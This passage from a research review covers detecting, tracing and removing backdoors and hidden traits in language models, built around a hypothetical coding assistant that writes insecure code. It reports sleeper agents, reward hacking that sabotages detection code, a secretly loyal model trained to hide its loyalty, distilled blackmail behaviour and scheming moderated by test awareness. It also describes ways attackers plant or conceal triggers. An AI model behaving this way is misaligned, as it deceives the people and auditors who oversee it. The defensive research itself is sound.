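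The search requires no knowledge of the planted behaviour, but the final check needs a suitable test, such as a security scanner for code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the method requires the model's weights and works best on fixed outputs. If the Alder assistant reacts to a line that imports a billing library, the method might well recover that line. It would probably still pass the assistant as clean, because the line raises the rate of insecure code only from 4 to 6 per cent and the method requires the rate to double.

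Memorisation may also help less when the trigger has no fixed wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a test on a model whose backdoor responds to users obsessed with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor. In the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained, the trigger appeared in 42 to 95 per cent of the leaked texts on average, depending on the model and task. The comparison is not quite fair to Microsoft's scanner, because the 512 texts all came from one sampling setting.

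### Eight hundred backdoored models

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested trigger recovery on a much wider range of backdoors. They made about 800 backdoored models from six base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The planted behaviours were answering harmful requests, labelling harmful prompts as safe, writing in a very negative tone, and disparaging a particular person. The triggers included the single token "pls", a phrase about the year, various names for Joe Biden, and slang typical of young people. For every setting, the researchers also trained a clean model on the same data without the poisoned examples.

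They assume that the defender has the weights and knows what the attack is meant to achieve. The defender does not have the training data or a clean copy of the model, and does not know whether the model has a backdoor. In a post about an earlier version of the work, Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can find a well-made backdoor without knowing its aim, because models contain countless harmless behaviours that work like backdoors. For instance, starting a prompt with "Respond Spanish:" makes a model answer in Spanish. Backdoors with fixed outputs seem to be an exception, since a model that answers unrelated questions with the same sentence is suspicious whatever the sentence is. For other backdoors, it seems reasonable to assume that the defender knows the aim, but this gives the defender part of the attribution in advance.

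The researchers found it easy to tell that something was wrong with many of the models. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, differed from those of the clean versions by −7.5 to +10 percentage points, while scores on three other general tests hardly changed. It also became easy to jailbreak many of the models, meaning to make them answer requests they should refuse. In one model, adding a random token to harmful requests typically produced an answer 53 per cent of the time. A defender, who has no clean version for comparison, could notice the jailbreaking but not the change in TruthfulQA scores.

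A careful attacker would try to avoid such side effects. To imitate one, Hughes and colleagues trained models to match the original's activations and outputs on clean inputs. This worked for the negative tone, where the backdoor produced the intended behaviour on about 68 per cent of triggered inputs (the attack success rate), excluding runs in which training ruined the model. For harmful requests, the same training mostly stopped the backdoor from forming, and the attack success rate was about 9 per cent, compared with 39 per cent without it.

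### Jailbreaks instead of triggers

Finding the planted trigger was much harder than noticing that a model was odd. Hughes and colleagues tried two searches that use gradients, which indicate how to change a prompt to bring the model closer to a chosen response. One looked for text that would get the model to comply with harmful requests. The other also tried to change the activations along the direction associated with refusal. Both searches found generic jailbreaks but never the planted trigger, so their recovery rate was 0 per cent. The abstract of the earlier version, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, warns that searches for backdoors in poisoned models are likely to have this result.

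A score based on curvature recovered the planted trigger 42 per cent of the time. The idea behind it is that a jailbreak weakens a refusal while the weights that produce refusals are still at work, whereas a planted trigger sends the computation around those weights. Let *B* measure how strongly the activations point in the refusal direction. *B* depends on the model's weights *θ* and the input *x*. The mixed second derivative ∂²*B*/∂*θ*∂*x* describes how a small change in the input alters the influence of the weights on refusal, and its largest singular value, σ₁, measures the strength of that link. The score for a candidate *c* is the ratio

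*ρ*(*c*) = σ₁(prompt with *c*) / σ₁(prompt without *c*)

A ratio near 1 means the refusal weights are as involved as before, while a low ratio suggests that the candidate bypasses them. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes and colleagues use this ratio as a filter. Among candidates that often produce the harmful behaviour, keeping only those with a ratio of 0.80 or less removes most jailbreaks and retains nearly all the planted triggers.

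The figures of 42 and 0 per cent come from tasks of unequal difficulty, because the gradient searches had to assemble a string from scratch, while the curvature method scanned a list of candidates. A simpler scan in *ToxScreen* also works from a list. It tries about 24,000 random tokens and the planted trigger on some 150 prompts each and ranks them by attack success rate. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. But the researchers had put it on the list, so the result shows how well the scan recognises a trigger that is already among the candidates. A defender could find any one-token trigger by trying the whole vocabulary, but for a two-token trigger, a list of 24,000 tokens gives 576 million pairs to try.

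Ranking first can mean little for a trigger. In one model that was supposed to label harmful prompts as unsafe, 97 per cent of random tokens changed the label just as the trigger did. In another model, the trigger ranked 345th because many other tokens worked better.

Triggers based on a topic were even harder to identify. A model trained to react to names for Joe Biden also reacted to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", with attack success rates of up to 97 per cent. An auditor could recover the general category of prominent American politicians, but might well name the wrong one as the planted trigger. The models that disparage Elon Musk do so whenever he comes up, so there is no added word for a scan to find. Hughes and colleagues consider this the stealthiest attack in the benchmark, because a defender must already suspect who the target is. Lamerton and Roger's auditors had the same difficulty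 and got results only when they knew the politician's name.

### Recovering the meaning of a trigger

Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) looked for triggers of this kind inside the model. Their methods assume that the auditor knows the planted response but not its trigger. The main method searches for a steering vector that makes the model give this response to ordinary prompts, then uses a sparse autoencoder to break the vector into readable features. If adding the feature for fruit makes the model produce the planted response, fruit is probably the trigger.

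They tested the methods on three toy versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each with a fixed planted response. One refused to answer anything related to fruit. Another reacted only to fruit and snow sports together, and the best method recovered both halves of this trigger at once. Hua built the third model and told Qin its planted response but not its trigger. The search returned eight features, including astrological signs, divine guidance and irrelevant ones such as email. Qin tested prompts with different combinations of these features and worked out that the trigger was astrology combined with prophetic language.

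The triggers in the toy models may have been unusually easy to recover, because the planted responses were fixed and related to the trigger, as in "I won't answer because I don't like fruit". However, the simplest method also found the fruit trigger from "I won't answer" alone.

The methods failed in more realistic settings. The researchers trained a model on invented documents about a study showing that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Starting from the model's warnings about bananas, they tried to recover the connection to peanuts. The search found vectors that produced the warnings, but none of the leading features was related to peanuts. In an ordinary Llama model, they started from the answer "Phobos and Deimos" and tried to recover Mars, the planet with those two moons. The method that had worked best on the toy models found nothing related to Mars. The simplest method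 found a feature for Martian minerals at one of the three layers they tried, among nine unrelated features.

Like the generic jailbreaks that Hughes and colleagues found, these vectors can produce the behaviour but are not what normally produces it. *LLM Forensics* (2026), which studies models that switch from English to French or German when they see a fixed trigger, suggests a possible reason. Some internal features detect triggered prompts almost perfectly but do not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain features elsewhere in the model stops it. A search that works backwards from the behaviour may therefore find the features that carry it out but not the ones that detect the trigger.

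Another approach is to train the poisoned model to identify its own trigger, which *From Poisoned to Aware* does with reinforcement learning. An auditor can check the model's answer as they would any other candidate trigger, by trying it.

### Who planted the backdoor

Recovering the trigger and the planted behaviour does not identify who planted them. For example, the 41 models in Microsoft's main test all have the same trigger and planted output, but Bullwinkel and colleagues made only 39 of them and downloaded the other two from a public repository. An investigator could not tell from the recovered triggers which two were downloaded.

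The kind of trigger may still be a clue. A secret password suggests that the planter meant to use the backdoor personally or let someone else use it. In the Alder case, the trigger is a billing library that competitors routinely use, which suggests that the planter wanted them to receive bad code without having to do anything more to cause it. But somebody trying to frame Alder would choose the same library. The trigger is most useful as a search term. An investigator with access to the training data can search for files that import the billing library, then for records of who uploaded them.

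## Tracing misbehaviour to its training data and changing that data

An auditor can search the training data for a trigger, such as a billing library, only after identifying it. Training-data attribution starts from the misbehaviour instead, and scores each training example by how much it contributed. The developer can then read the highest-scoring examples, remove or rewrite them, and retrain the model.

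### Influence functions

The direct way to measure an example's contribution is to retrain the model without it and see what changes. Nobody can afford to do this for millions of examples, so influence functions estimate the result from the finished model. Let *f* be a measure of the misbehaviour, *n* the number of training examples, and *L*ᵢ the loss on example *i*, which is how badly the model fits that example. Removing the example and retraining changes *f* by about

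Δ*f* ≈ (1/*n*) ∇*f*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*ᵢ

The gradient ∇*L*ᵢ lists how the loss on the example would change with each weight, and ∇*f* does the same for the measure of misbehaviour. *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss over the training data. It measures how sharply that loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values.

Suppose a toy model has a single weight *θ*, the number of security holes it puts in each file of code it writes. It learns from three files with 1, 2 and 9 holes, and the loss on each is half the squared difference between *θ* and the file's number of holes. Training sets *θ* to the average, 4. The misbehaviour *f* is *θ* itself, so ∇*f* is 1, and *H* is also 1. For the third file the gradient is 4 − 9 = −5, so the formula predicts that removing the file changes *θ* by −5/3.

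| Holes in the file | Gradient | Estimated change in *θ* if removed | Actual change after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | +1.00 | +1.50 |
| 2 | 2 | +0.67 | +1.00 |
| 9 | −5 | −1.67 | −2.50 |

The estimates rank the files correctly but are a third too small, because the formula assumes that each example is a tiny part of the data. With thousands of examples, this error almost disappears. Estimates for language models have other sources of error. Training usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum, and *H* has a row and a column for each of the model's billions of weights, so researchers have to use approximations such as EK-FAC.

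### Cheaper scores

Some methods leave out *H* and only check whether a training example's gradient points the same way as the gradient for examples of the misbehaviour. Others use activations. Rosser, Lee and colleagues, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tried two scores of this kind:

*s*(*x*) = *ŵ*·(*h*(*x*) − *μ*)

*s*(*x*) = *v̂*·(*h*after(*x*) − *h*before(*x*))

The first is an ordinary probe, where *h*(*x*) is the average activation vector for document *x*, *μ* is the average over all documents, and *ŵ* is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. The second measures how far fine-tuning moved the model's activations on the document along *v̂*, the direction in which it moved them on prompts that bring out the misbehaviour. A developer can also have an AI judge read and rate every document.

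In *Concept Influence*, Kowal and colleagues (2026) estimated each training example's influence on a direction that represents a trait, rather than on a particular answer. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on data such as bad medical advice and insecure code, then looked for the examples that had made it "evil". Their method separated harmful from harmless examples better than ordinary influence functions did, and simple probes did about as well with less than a tenth of the computation. Training on only the top-ranked 10 to 20 per cent of the data could produce a significantly more "evil" model than training on all of it, which is good evidence that the ranking had found examples that contributed to the trait.

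### Preference data in an open model

To check an attribution method, researchers have to know which training examples caused the behaviour. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) points out that nobody knows this for real training data, so most tests use examples that the researchers planted. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Xiao and Aranguri of Goodfire instead studied a flaw that nobody had planted and tested their explanation by retraining the model.

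OLMo 2 7B is an open model whose developer published its training data and intermediate versions. One stage of its training, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the accepted answer more likely relative to the rejected one. After this stage, the model complied with many harmful requests if they came with a formatting instruction. For example, it always refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but complied 95 per cent of the time when the request included "no more than 50 words".

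Xiao and Aranguri collected 150 harmful requests that the model refused before DPO but answered afterwards, only when the request included a formatting instruction. For each request, they ran the refusal and the harmful answer through the pre-DPO model and subtracted the refusal's activations from the harmful answer's. They used the average difference as their probe. Adding it to the pre-DPO model's activations made that model comply too, again only when the request included a formatting instruction.

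They then subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the accepted one in each of the 378,000 training pairs, and ranked the pairs by how closely this difference matched the probe. In the top-ranked pairs, the accepted answer complied with an objectionable request and the rejected answer refused it. The developer had used GPT-4o to score the answers and pick the accepted one, so the likely cause was that this grading process sometimes scored compliance above refusal.

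Retraining without the top 30,000 pairs, about 8 per cent of the data, reduced harmful answers by 63 per cent on 120 prompts from real users. Keeping the pairs but swapping the accepted and rejected answers reduced them by 78 per cent, with a small loss in mathematical ability. Twenty models had written the answers in the training data, and dropping all pairs that involved the four worst models reduced harmful answers by 84 per cent. However, which four models ranked worst depended on the ranking method.

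Using the probe to choose 30,000 pairs to remove reduced the behaviour more than using either a gradient method or an AI judge that compared the toxicity of the two answers. The other two methods did better when the smallest number of pairs was removed. Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30 with the probe (excluding the cost of building it), $320 with the gradient method and $500 with the judge.

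### When removing the examples changes little

Rosser, Lee and colleagues first tried their methods on a problem with a known answer. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which causes emergent misalignment, mixed with 6,000 harmless conversations. For each method, they then removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest and retrained the model.

| Method | Share of the bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
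|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random removal | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| Influence functions (EK-FAC) | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activation shift | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| AI judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |

The judge probably did best because anyone can recognise bad financial advice by reading it. Influence functions removed more of the bad examples than the activation method did but reduced the misalignment less, so some bad examples evidently contribute more to it than others.

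The researchers then applied the same methods to seven habits that the model OLMo 3 7B acquired in a scaled-down version of its normal fine-tuning, on about 25,000 examples. The habits included using bold type, presenting both sides of a question and telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the top-ranked 10 per cent of the examples mostly reduced these habits no more than removing random examples did, and removing 25 per cent was not much better. Only about 0.2 per cent of the examples contained anything like "your feelings are valid", yet removing 10 per cent of the data did not make such phrases less common in the model's answers. Even removing all bold type from the training data did not reduce the share of answers that used it.

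A model fine-tuned only on coding problems developed most of the same habits. Rosser, Lee and colleagues think that earlier training had already taught the model an assistant's character, including these habits, and that almost any fine-tuning on assistant data brings it out. If so, an auditor who searches the fine-tuning data is looking in the wrong place. Their fine-tuning used a 1 per cent sample of the data and trained only a small set of added weights, so the full process might teach more of these habits directly.

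Refusing harmful requests was the clear exception. Removing the top-ranked examples reduced refusals, and adding such examples to the coding data brought them back. The flaw that Xiao and Aranguri traced also involved refusal, so their method may work less well on other behaviours. The Alder assistant's flaw, which comes from three hundred files, should be easier to filter out than a habit like using bold type. But an AI judge would have more trouble recognising a subtle hole in a login check than bad financial advice.

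### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

Developers often train a student model on a teacher model's answers, which is called distillation. The student can pick up traits that no single answer shows. In subliminal learning, for example, a student acquires its teacher's preference for owls from answers that have nothing to do with owls. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues found that a single steering vector accounts for this effect (*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, 2026).

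Subliminal learning rarely works unless the teacher and student started from the same base model. *Open distillation of hereditary traits* (Conmy, 2026) found that traits still passed between teachers and students from different model families. One teacher, Gemma 4 31B, almost always blackmails in a test where an AI agent can exploit somebody's affair. The student, a Nemotron model, did so in 4.7 per cent of runs before distillation and 26 per cent afterwards. Removing the 844 of 20,000 prompts that involved role-play, the most obviously related material, left the rate at 26 per cent. When Conmy kept those prompts but replaced Gemma's answers with answers from a model that rarely blackmails, the rate fell to 8.7 per cent.

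Conmy found a similar pattern with political censorship. A small Llama model denied about 1 per cent of a set of documented facts that are unwelcome to the Chinese government. After training on answers from the Chinese model Qwen3.5-9B, it denied about 35 per cent, although Conmy had removed the only four answers, out of 20,000, that touched on sensitive Chinese topics. Adding 660 questions about China with honest answers from another model reduced the denials to about 5 per cent. Conmy made this repair without knowing which examples had passed on the censorship, but it did require knowing which topic to cover.

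One hypothesis in *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) may explain why replacement works better than deletion. It holds that the student infers from all its data what kind of assistant would give such answers, and that this assistant has the unwanted trait. Deleting a few answers would leave that inference intact, while answers from another teacher would be evidence against it. The hypothesis fits a result in *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation* (Koghuashvili, 2026), where students learned to rationalise breaking a rule from a teacher's answers to dilemmas in which no answer broke any rule.

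A student model does not always inherit its teacher's traits. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained models on answers from the heavily censored DeepSeek V4 Flash to improve their financial reasoning. The students were no more censored than they had been before this training. Conmy's prompts covered a general range of tasks, which may explain why the results differ. Yu and colleagues work for a company that sells models made this way.

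### Identifying the hidden trait

In *GhostBusters* (November 2026), Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried to identify such a trait from the data. They used datasets from the earlier *Phantom Transfer*, in which a teacher model with a planted preference answers ordinary prompts and passes the preference on to its student models. Their method, GradDiff, identified the trait without anyone specifying in advance what to look for.

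*Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), an AI-written summary on the website Barlark, gives more detail, though its figures deserve some caution. By this account, the teachers favoured Ronald Reagan, Catholicism, Stalin or the United Kingdom. Each dataset had 4,000 poisoned answers, with all open references filtered out, and a clean version of every answer. GradDiff returned the themes of US politics, devotional language, Soviet history and British spelling. These are close to the planted preferences but not the same, so an investigator would still have to work out that "US politics" meant Reagan. Hughes and colleagues had the same problem with their Joe Biden trigger.

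Once the researchers knew the trait, they could use attribution to roughly halve it. According to Barlark, the student model trained on poisoned data mentioned the favoured subject in 63 per cent of its test answers. The rate fell to 31 per cent when a new attribution method, SwapMagic, chose 1 per cent of the poisoned answers to replace with their clean versions. It fell only to 54 per cent when an AI judge chose the answers, and to 61 per cent when they were chosen at random. An attacker could also use SwapMagic to plant the trait. Replacing half the answers in a clean dataset with poisoned ones chosen by SwapMagic produced a rate of 66 per cent, compared with 0 per cent when the poisoned answers were chosen at random.

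These conditions were very favourable, because a developer with a contaminated dataset would not normally have a clean version of every answer. Preliminary tests in more realistic settings failed, according to the same summary.

### Changing what the examples teach

Inoculation prompting keeps the bad examples but changes the instructions that come with them. In one of the first papers on the technique, from 2025, Tan and colleagues trained a model on answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. When they told the model in the training prompts that it always speaks Spanish, it learned to write in capitals but still answered in English once they removed that instruction. Because the instruction already accounted for the Spanish, training put little pressure on the model to use Spanish in general.

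Anthropic used this technique in a 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a model on documents that described ways of cheating on programming tasks. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, on real Anthropic training tasks that they knew it could cheat on. When the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. For example, when it worked on code meant to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code about 12 per cent of the time. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

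The researchers thought the model had learned from its earlier training text that cheating goes together with other bad conduct, so rewarding it for cheating pushed it towards bad conduct in general. If so, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable should break the connection. When they added a line saying this to the instructions, the final misalignment fell by 75 to 90 per cent, even though the model still cheated on more than 99 per cent of the tasks. The same remedy would not repair the Alder assistant, where the problem is the narrow behaviour itself rather than its spread.

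How the technique works is not settled. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) compare it with a method that adds a trait's steering vector to the activations during training, and ask whether the two protect the model in the same way. The technique may also leave some misalignment in the model. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment, so that it appears only when the context contains certain triggers.

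*Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding clean data can increase misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned a small model on reward-hacking examples that carried an inoculation prompt. It gave misaligned answers about 7 per cent of the time, much like the model before fine-tuning. They then mixed in clean examples with an ordinary prompt, so that only 20 per cent of the data was poisoned. The rate of misalignment did not change with the ordinary prompt, but it rose to 16 per cent with the inoculation prompt. Without the clean examples, the data did not distinguish whether the bad behaviour depended on the task or on the prompt. The clean examples tied it to the inoculation prompt, which became a trigger.

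This is also a problem for data attribution, because an example's effect depends on the rest of the dataset. An auditor who tested the three hundred files of login code by training a model on them alone might find no effect and wrongly clear them.

### Using a filter that misses some examples

Filtering also fails when the detector misses some bad examples, because the model can learn the behaviour from those that remain. Penalising the examples that a monitor catches during reinforcement learning can be worse, because it teaches the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called GRAFT, which keeps the flagged examples but lets them change only a separate set of added weights. The developer deletes these weights after training.

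Deleting these weights can also prevent cheating that the monitor never caught, probably because the added weights learn to cheat first and the rest of the model then has less to gain from learning it. The accompanying paper, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), reports that the method reduced or stopped cheating in models with up to 8 billion parameters while preserving their improvement on the intended tasks. It reports a similar effect when Qwen3-32B was trained on a stronger model's transcripts that contained cheating. An imperfect detector was therefore enough for a repair, but the developer has to use it during training, so an auditor who receives the finished model cannot use GRAFT.

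### What an outside auditor can use

Nearly all these repairs require the training data and another training run. In the experiments by Rosser, Lee and colleagues, retraining cost more and took longer than all the attribution methods, even though they trained only a small set of weights on 1 per cent of the data. An outside auditor usually has neither the data nor the means to retrain a large model, so can at most tell the developer where to look.

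An auditor who has the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning can recover some information about the fine-tuning data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared the two versions' activations on the first few words of unrelated text. When they added the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations, the model wrote text that resembled the fine-tuning data. This can reveal the subject of the data, but not the individual files or where they came from. The traces in the activations also largely disappeared when the researchers mixed ordinary text into the fine-tuning data, which an attacker could do too.

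Forethought expects defenders to have a strong advantage over data poisoners if developers keep tamper-proof records of all their training data. It doubts that audits of the finished model will be enough without these records. The Forethought author suspected in January 2026 that leading companies did not yet keep them.

Even complete records may not show which examples an attacker planted. Forethought describes an attacker who gets the weights partway through training, makes a copy secretly loyal, and searches for innocent-looking data that would push the original model's weights in the same direction. An influence function might rank that data highly, but someone reading it would find nothing wrong.

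Records of where each example came from are more useful for working out who was responsible. Xiao and Aranguri used such records to trace the harmful pairs to particular models, but those models had only answered the prompts they were given. GPT-4o chose the accepted answers using a rubric. There is no sign that anyone wanted OLMo to comply with harmful requests, but deliberate tampering with the grading would have produced the same ranking.

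## Experiments in removing behaviour and knowledge

A company that has downloaded somebody else's model usually can't correct the training data and retrain, so it has to train the finished weights a little further or edit them directly. Either method can remove a bad behaviour from the test results within minutes, but showing that the model no longer has the behaviour is much harder.

### Three tests for a repair

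The known-case test runs the repaired model on inputs that used to trigger the misbehaviour. For the Alder assistant, these would be competitors' projects that import the billing library. The unseen-case test uses inputs not used in the repair, such as another competitor, another programming language or an older version of the library. An assistant trained to write sound code whenever the import line appears could pass the known-case test and fail the unseen-case test.

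In the relearning test, the auditor retrains the repaired model on a few bad examples. A capable model can learn almost any behaviour from examples, so the test also needs a comparison model that never had the flaw, retrained in the same way. If the flaw was writing weak login code and both models start to write it at the same rate, the repair has probably worked.

### Safety training

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) built the backdoored models that MacDiarmid and colleagues later probed, and put them through the usual kinds of safety training. These were supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded good behaviour, and adversarial training, which involves finding prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and training the model against them. The backdoors survived all three. They were most persistent in the largest models and in models that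 had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers, even after the researchers trained those models to answer without writing out their reasoning. Adversarial training could also make a backdoor harder to detect, by teaching the model to recognise its real trigger more precisely and so behave well on everything the testers tried.

Later work shows that this result depends on the backdoor. *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (Price et al., 2024) trained models to misbehave when they read headlines from after their training data ended. Fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers removed these backdoors effectively but did poorly on backdoors with simpler triggers. The difference was smaller in the larger model.

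The result also depends on how the training changes the weights. Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. The adapter changes a weight matrix by Δ*W* = *BA*, where *A* condenses the layer's input to a few numbers, often eight, and *B* turns those numbers into a change in the output. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) reports that a model with a backdoor in its original weights typically still has an attack success rate near 100 per cent after LoRA training on clean data. Training all the weights gave mixed results. In one group of tests, the attack success rate afterwards was 14 per cent on film reviews, 90 per cent on product reviews and 100 per cent on a grammar task. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't tell how well the backdoor still works after training.

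Constitutional AI, another common kind of safety training, uses written principles. A model criticises answers against the principles and rewrites them, and the developer trains on the rewritten answers. A later stage rewards answers that a judge model scores highly against the same principles. In 2026, researchers used this method for the opposite purpose. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Lamerton and Roger's secretly loyal model and wrote a constitution that rewarded it for finding more varied ways to help the politician it was loyal to, while reacting only to the right users and keeping that loyalty hidden.

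It worked, in that the variety of the model's actions, measured as entropy over five categories, rose from 0.54 to 0.81, and the model attacked the credibility of the politician's opponents for the first time. The model also became more selective about when it acted, despite having more ways to act. It stayed dormant for a substitute politician in 92 per cent of tests, up from 74 per cent. Auditors who didn't know the politician's name detected nothing in either version. Those who knew it succeeded 10 per cent of the time with the original and 19 per cent with the final version.

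The evidence comes from one small model and one politician, and an AI judge did nearly all the scoring. The experiment also doesn't test whether an honest constitution would remove the loyalty. It does show that an attacker with access to a later stage of training can broaden a narrow loyalty, and that any protection from constitutional training comes from the constitution's content.

In a 2025 study, OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research tried to stop models from scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that the developer or user would reject. They gave OpenAI's o3 written principles against covert action and trained it to reason about them before acting. On 26 evaluations unlike those used in training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

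However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness made covert actions rarer. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better recognition of tests. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, the absence of a test works like a backdoor's trigger, and researchers cannot reproduce that trigger in any test the model recognises.

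### Removing a backdoor without its trigger

Safety training aims at good behaviour in general, while other methods are designed to disable whatever mechanism a backdoor relies on, without first finding the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this is possible for some simple functions, but the methods for language models are based on observed regularities rather than proofs.

Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, start from the observation that a clean model's activations change smoothly from one layer to the next, while a backdoored model's activations jump when the trigger is present. They measure the jump between layers *l* − 1 and *l* by the angle between the two activation vectors:

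*L*(cons) = average of 1 − cos(*h*ₗ, *h*ₗ₋₁) over all tokens and layers

If one layer has the activations (3, 4) and the next has (4, 3), the cosine is 0.96 and the loss is 0.04. If the next layer has (4, −3), the two vectors are at right angles and the loss is 1.

The defender has no triggered inputs on which to measure these jumps, so CROW imitates them. It runs the model on a clean text and calculates how a small change to each number in the input embeddings (the vectors that represent the words) would affect the consistency loss. It then moves every number by a small amount *ε* in whichever direction makes the loss worse, runs the model again on the altered embeddings, and trains the weights to reduce

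*L*(total) = *L*(language) + *α* *L*(cons, altered)

The first term keeps the model good at predicting text, and *α* sets the weight given to smoothness. Min and colleagues reason that a trigger starts as a small disturbance in the input that each layer amplifies. If each of 32 layers enlarged the disturbance by 20 per cent, it would grow about 340-fold. At 1 per cent per layer, it would grow by less than 40 per cent in total, too little to redirect the answer.

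Min and colleagues planted backdoors with 500 poisoned instructions, less than 1 per cent of the training data. They then repaired each model with 100 clean examples in less than four minutes on one graphics processor. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-2-7B, with ordinary fine-tuning on the same number of clean examples for comparison.

| Backdoor | No repair | Ordinary fine-tuning | CROW |
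|---|---|---|---|
| Negative tone, single trigger (BadNets) | 65.0% | 21.7% | 0.5% |
| Negative tone, composite trigger (CTBA) | 63.3% | 26.1% | 2.1% |
| Negative tone, several triggers (MTBA) | 18.6% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Negative tone, modelled on the sleeper agents | 5.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Refusing requests, single trigger (BadNets) | 94.5% | 98.5% | 19.6% |

Ordinary fine-tuning removed the weak backdoors and slightly strengthened the strongest one. The sleeper-agent row is poor evidence for either method because that backdoor hardly worked to begin with. On a backdoor that inserts a line of code, which is closer to the Alder case, CROW reduced the attack success rate to 0.9 per cent in CodeLlama-7B and 3.0 per cent in CodeLlama-13B. Its effect on general quality varied. Llama-2-7B's score on a standard test of helpfulness rose from 2.72 to 3.80, while Mistral-7B's fell from 5.18 to 4.54.

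Min and colleagues brought the 19.6 per cent in the bottom row below 3 per cent by raising *α*. They could do this because they knew the trigger and could see that the backdoor still worked. A defender without the trigger would see a model that behaves well and would have no reason to change the setting.

### The November 2026 reports of disarmed backdoors

*Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be mined"; Antipov, 2026), published in November 2026 on the Russian security site SecurityLab, describes three new defences. One, for backdoors the defender knows nothing about, comes from Li and Kim's *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, which appeared that year at the machine-learning conference ICLR. The defender makes several copies of the suspect model, plants a different backdoor in each, and compares the changes in these copies with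 those in control copies to find the components that the backdoors share. The defender then suppresses these components in the suspect model and retrains it briefly on ordinary tasks to restore its quality. According to Antipov, this worked on backdoors that altered the content of answers, caused needless refusals or added dangerous code.

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) relies on a similar hypothesis. Triggers can take any form, but every backdoor that unlocks harmful answers has to get past the model's refusals, so these backdoors may share a mechanism for doing so. A defender could then use their own backdoor as a stand-in for the unknown one. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger but still has to do some attribution, because they have to guess what the hidden backdoor does. An auditor of the Alder assistant would have to suspect insecure code before planting insecure-code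 backdoors in the copies.

The other two defences in the article assume more. One, also by Li and Kim, cleans a LoRA adapter by calculating and deleting the directions along which a backdoor acts, which reduced attack success from nearly 100 per cent to under 10 per cent. The other directs the backdoor into a separate block during training, and the developer switches the block off before release. This usually reduced attack success from 100 per cent to between 0 and 10 per cent. Like GRAFT, this second defence is useful only to someone who controls the training.

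Several adapter defences are very fast. In *LoRA-Patch*, Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) take under 20 seconds to build a correction that realigns the adapter's directions layer by layer, and they report that it suppressed five kinds of attack on three models. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers models that fill in a whole text gradually instead of writing it from left to right. The researchers first recovered the trigger and then used it to guide the repair, which cut average attack success from 95 to 1 per cent with almost no loss of quality. CROW did about as well on several backdoors without using the trigger, so knowing it may not improve results much. All these figures describe the repaired models before any further training.

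### Repaired models that relearn the backdoor

Companies routinely fine-tune the models they download. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) found that after defences had apparently removed backdoors from models, the models quickly relearned them when fine-tuned on very few poisoned examples.

Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, found the same with the newer defences and worked out why. They studied LoRA adapters for models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Their basic repair resembles Li and Kim's. They compare the adapter's output with and without extra words in the prompt, find the direction *u* in which the output changes most, and remove it from *B*:

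*B*′ = (*I* − *uu*ᵀ)*B*

This reduced attack success from 60 per cent to zero within five seconds. The extra words need not include the trigger. Adding a polite phrase such as "thank you" to twelve clean instructions revealed nearly the same direction, apparently because the adapter has only eight channels and the strongest amplifies almost any added phrase. The approach fails when a backdoor is spread evenly over all the channels.

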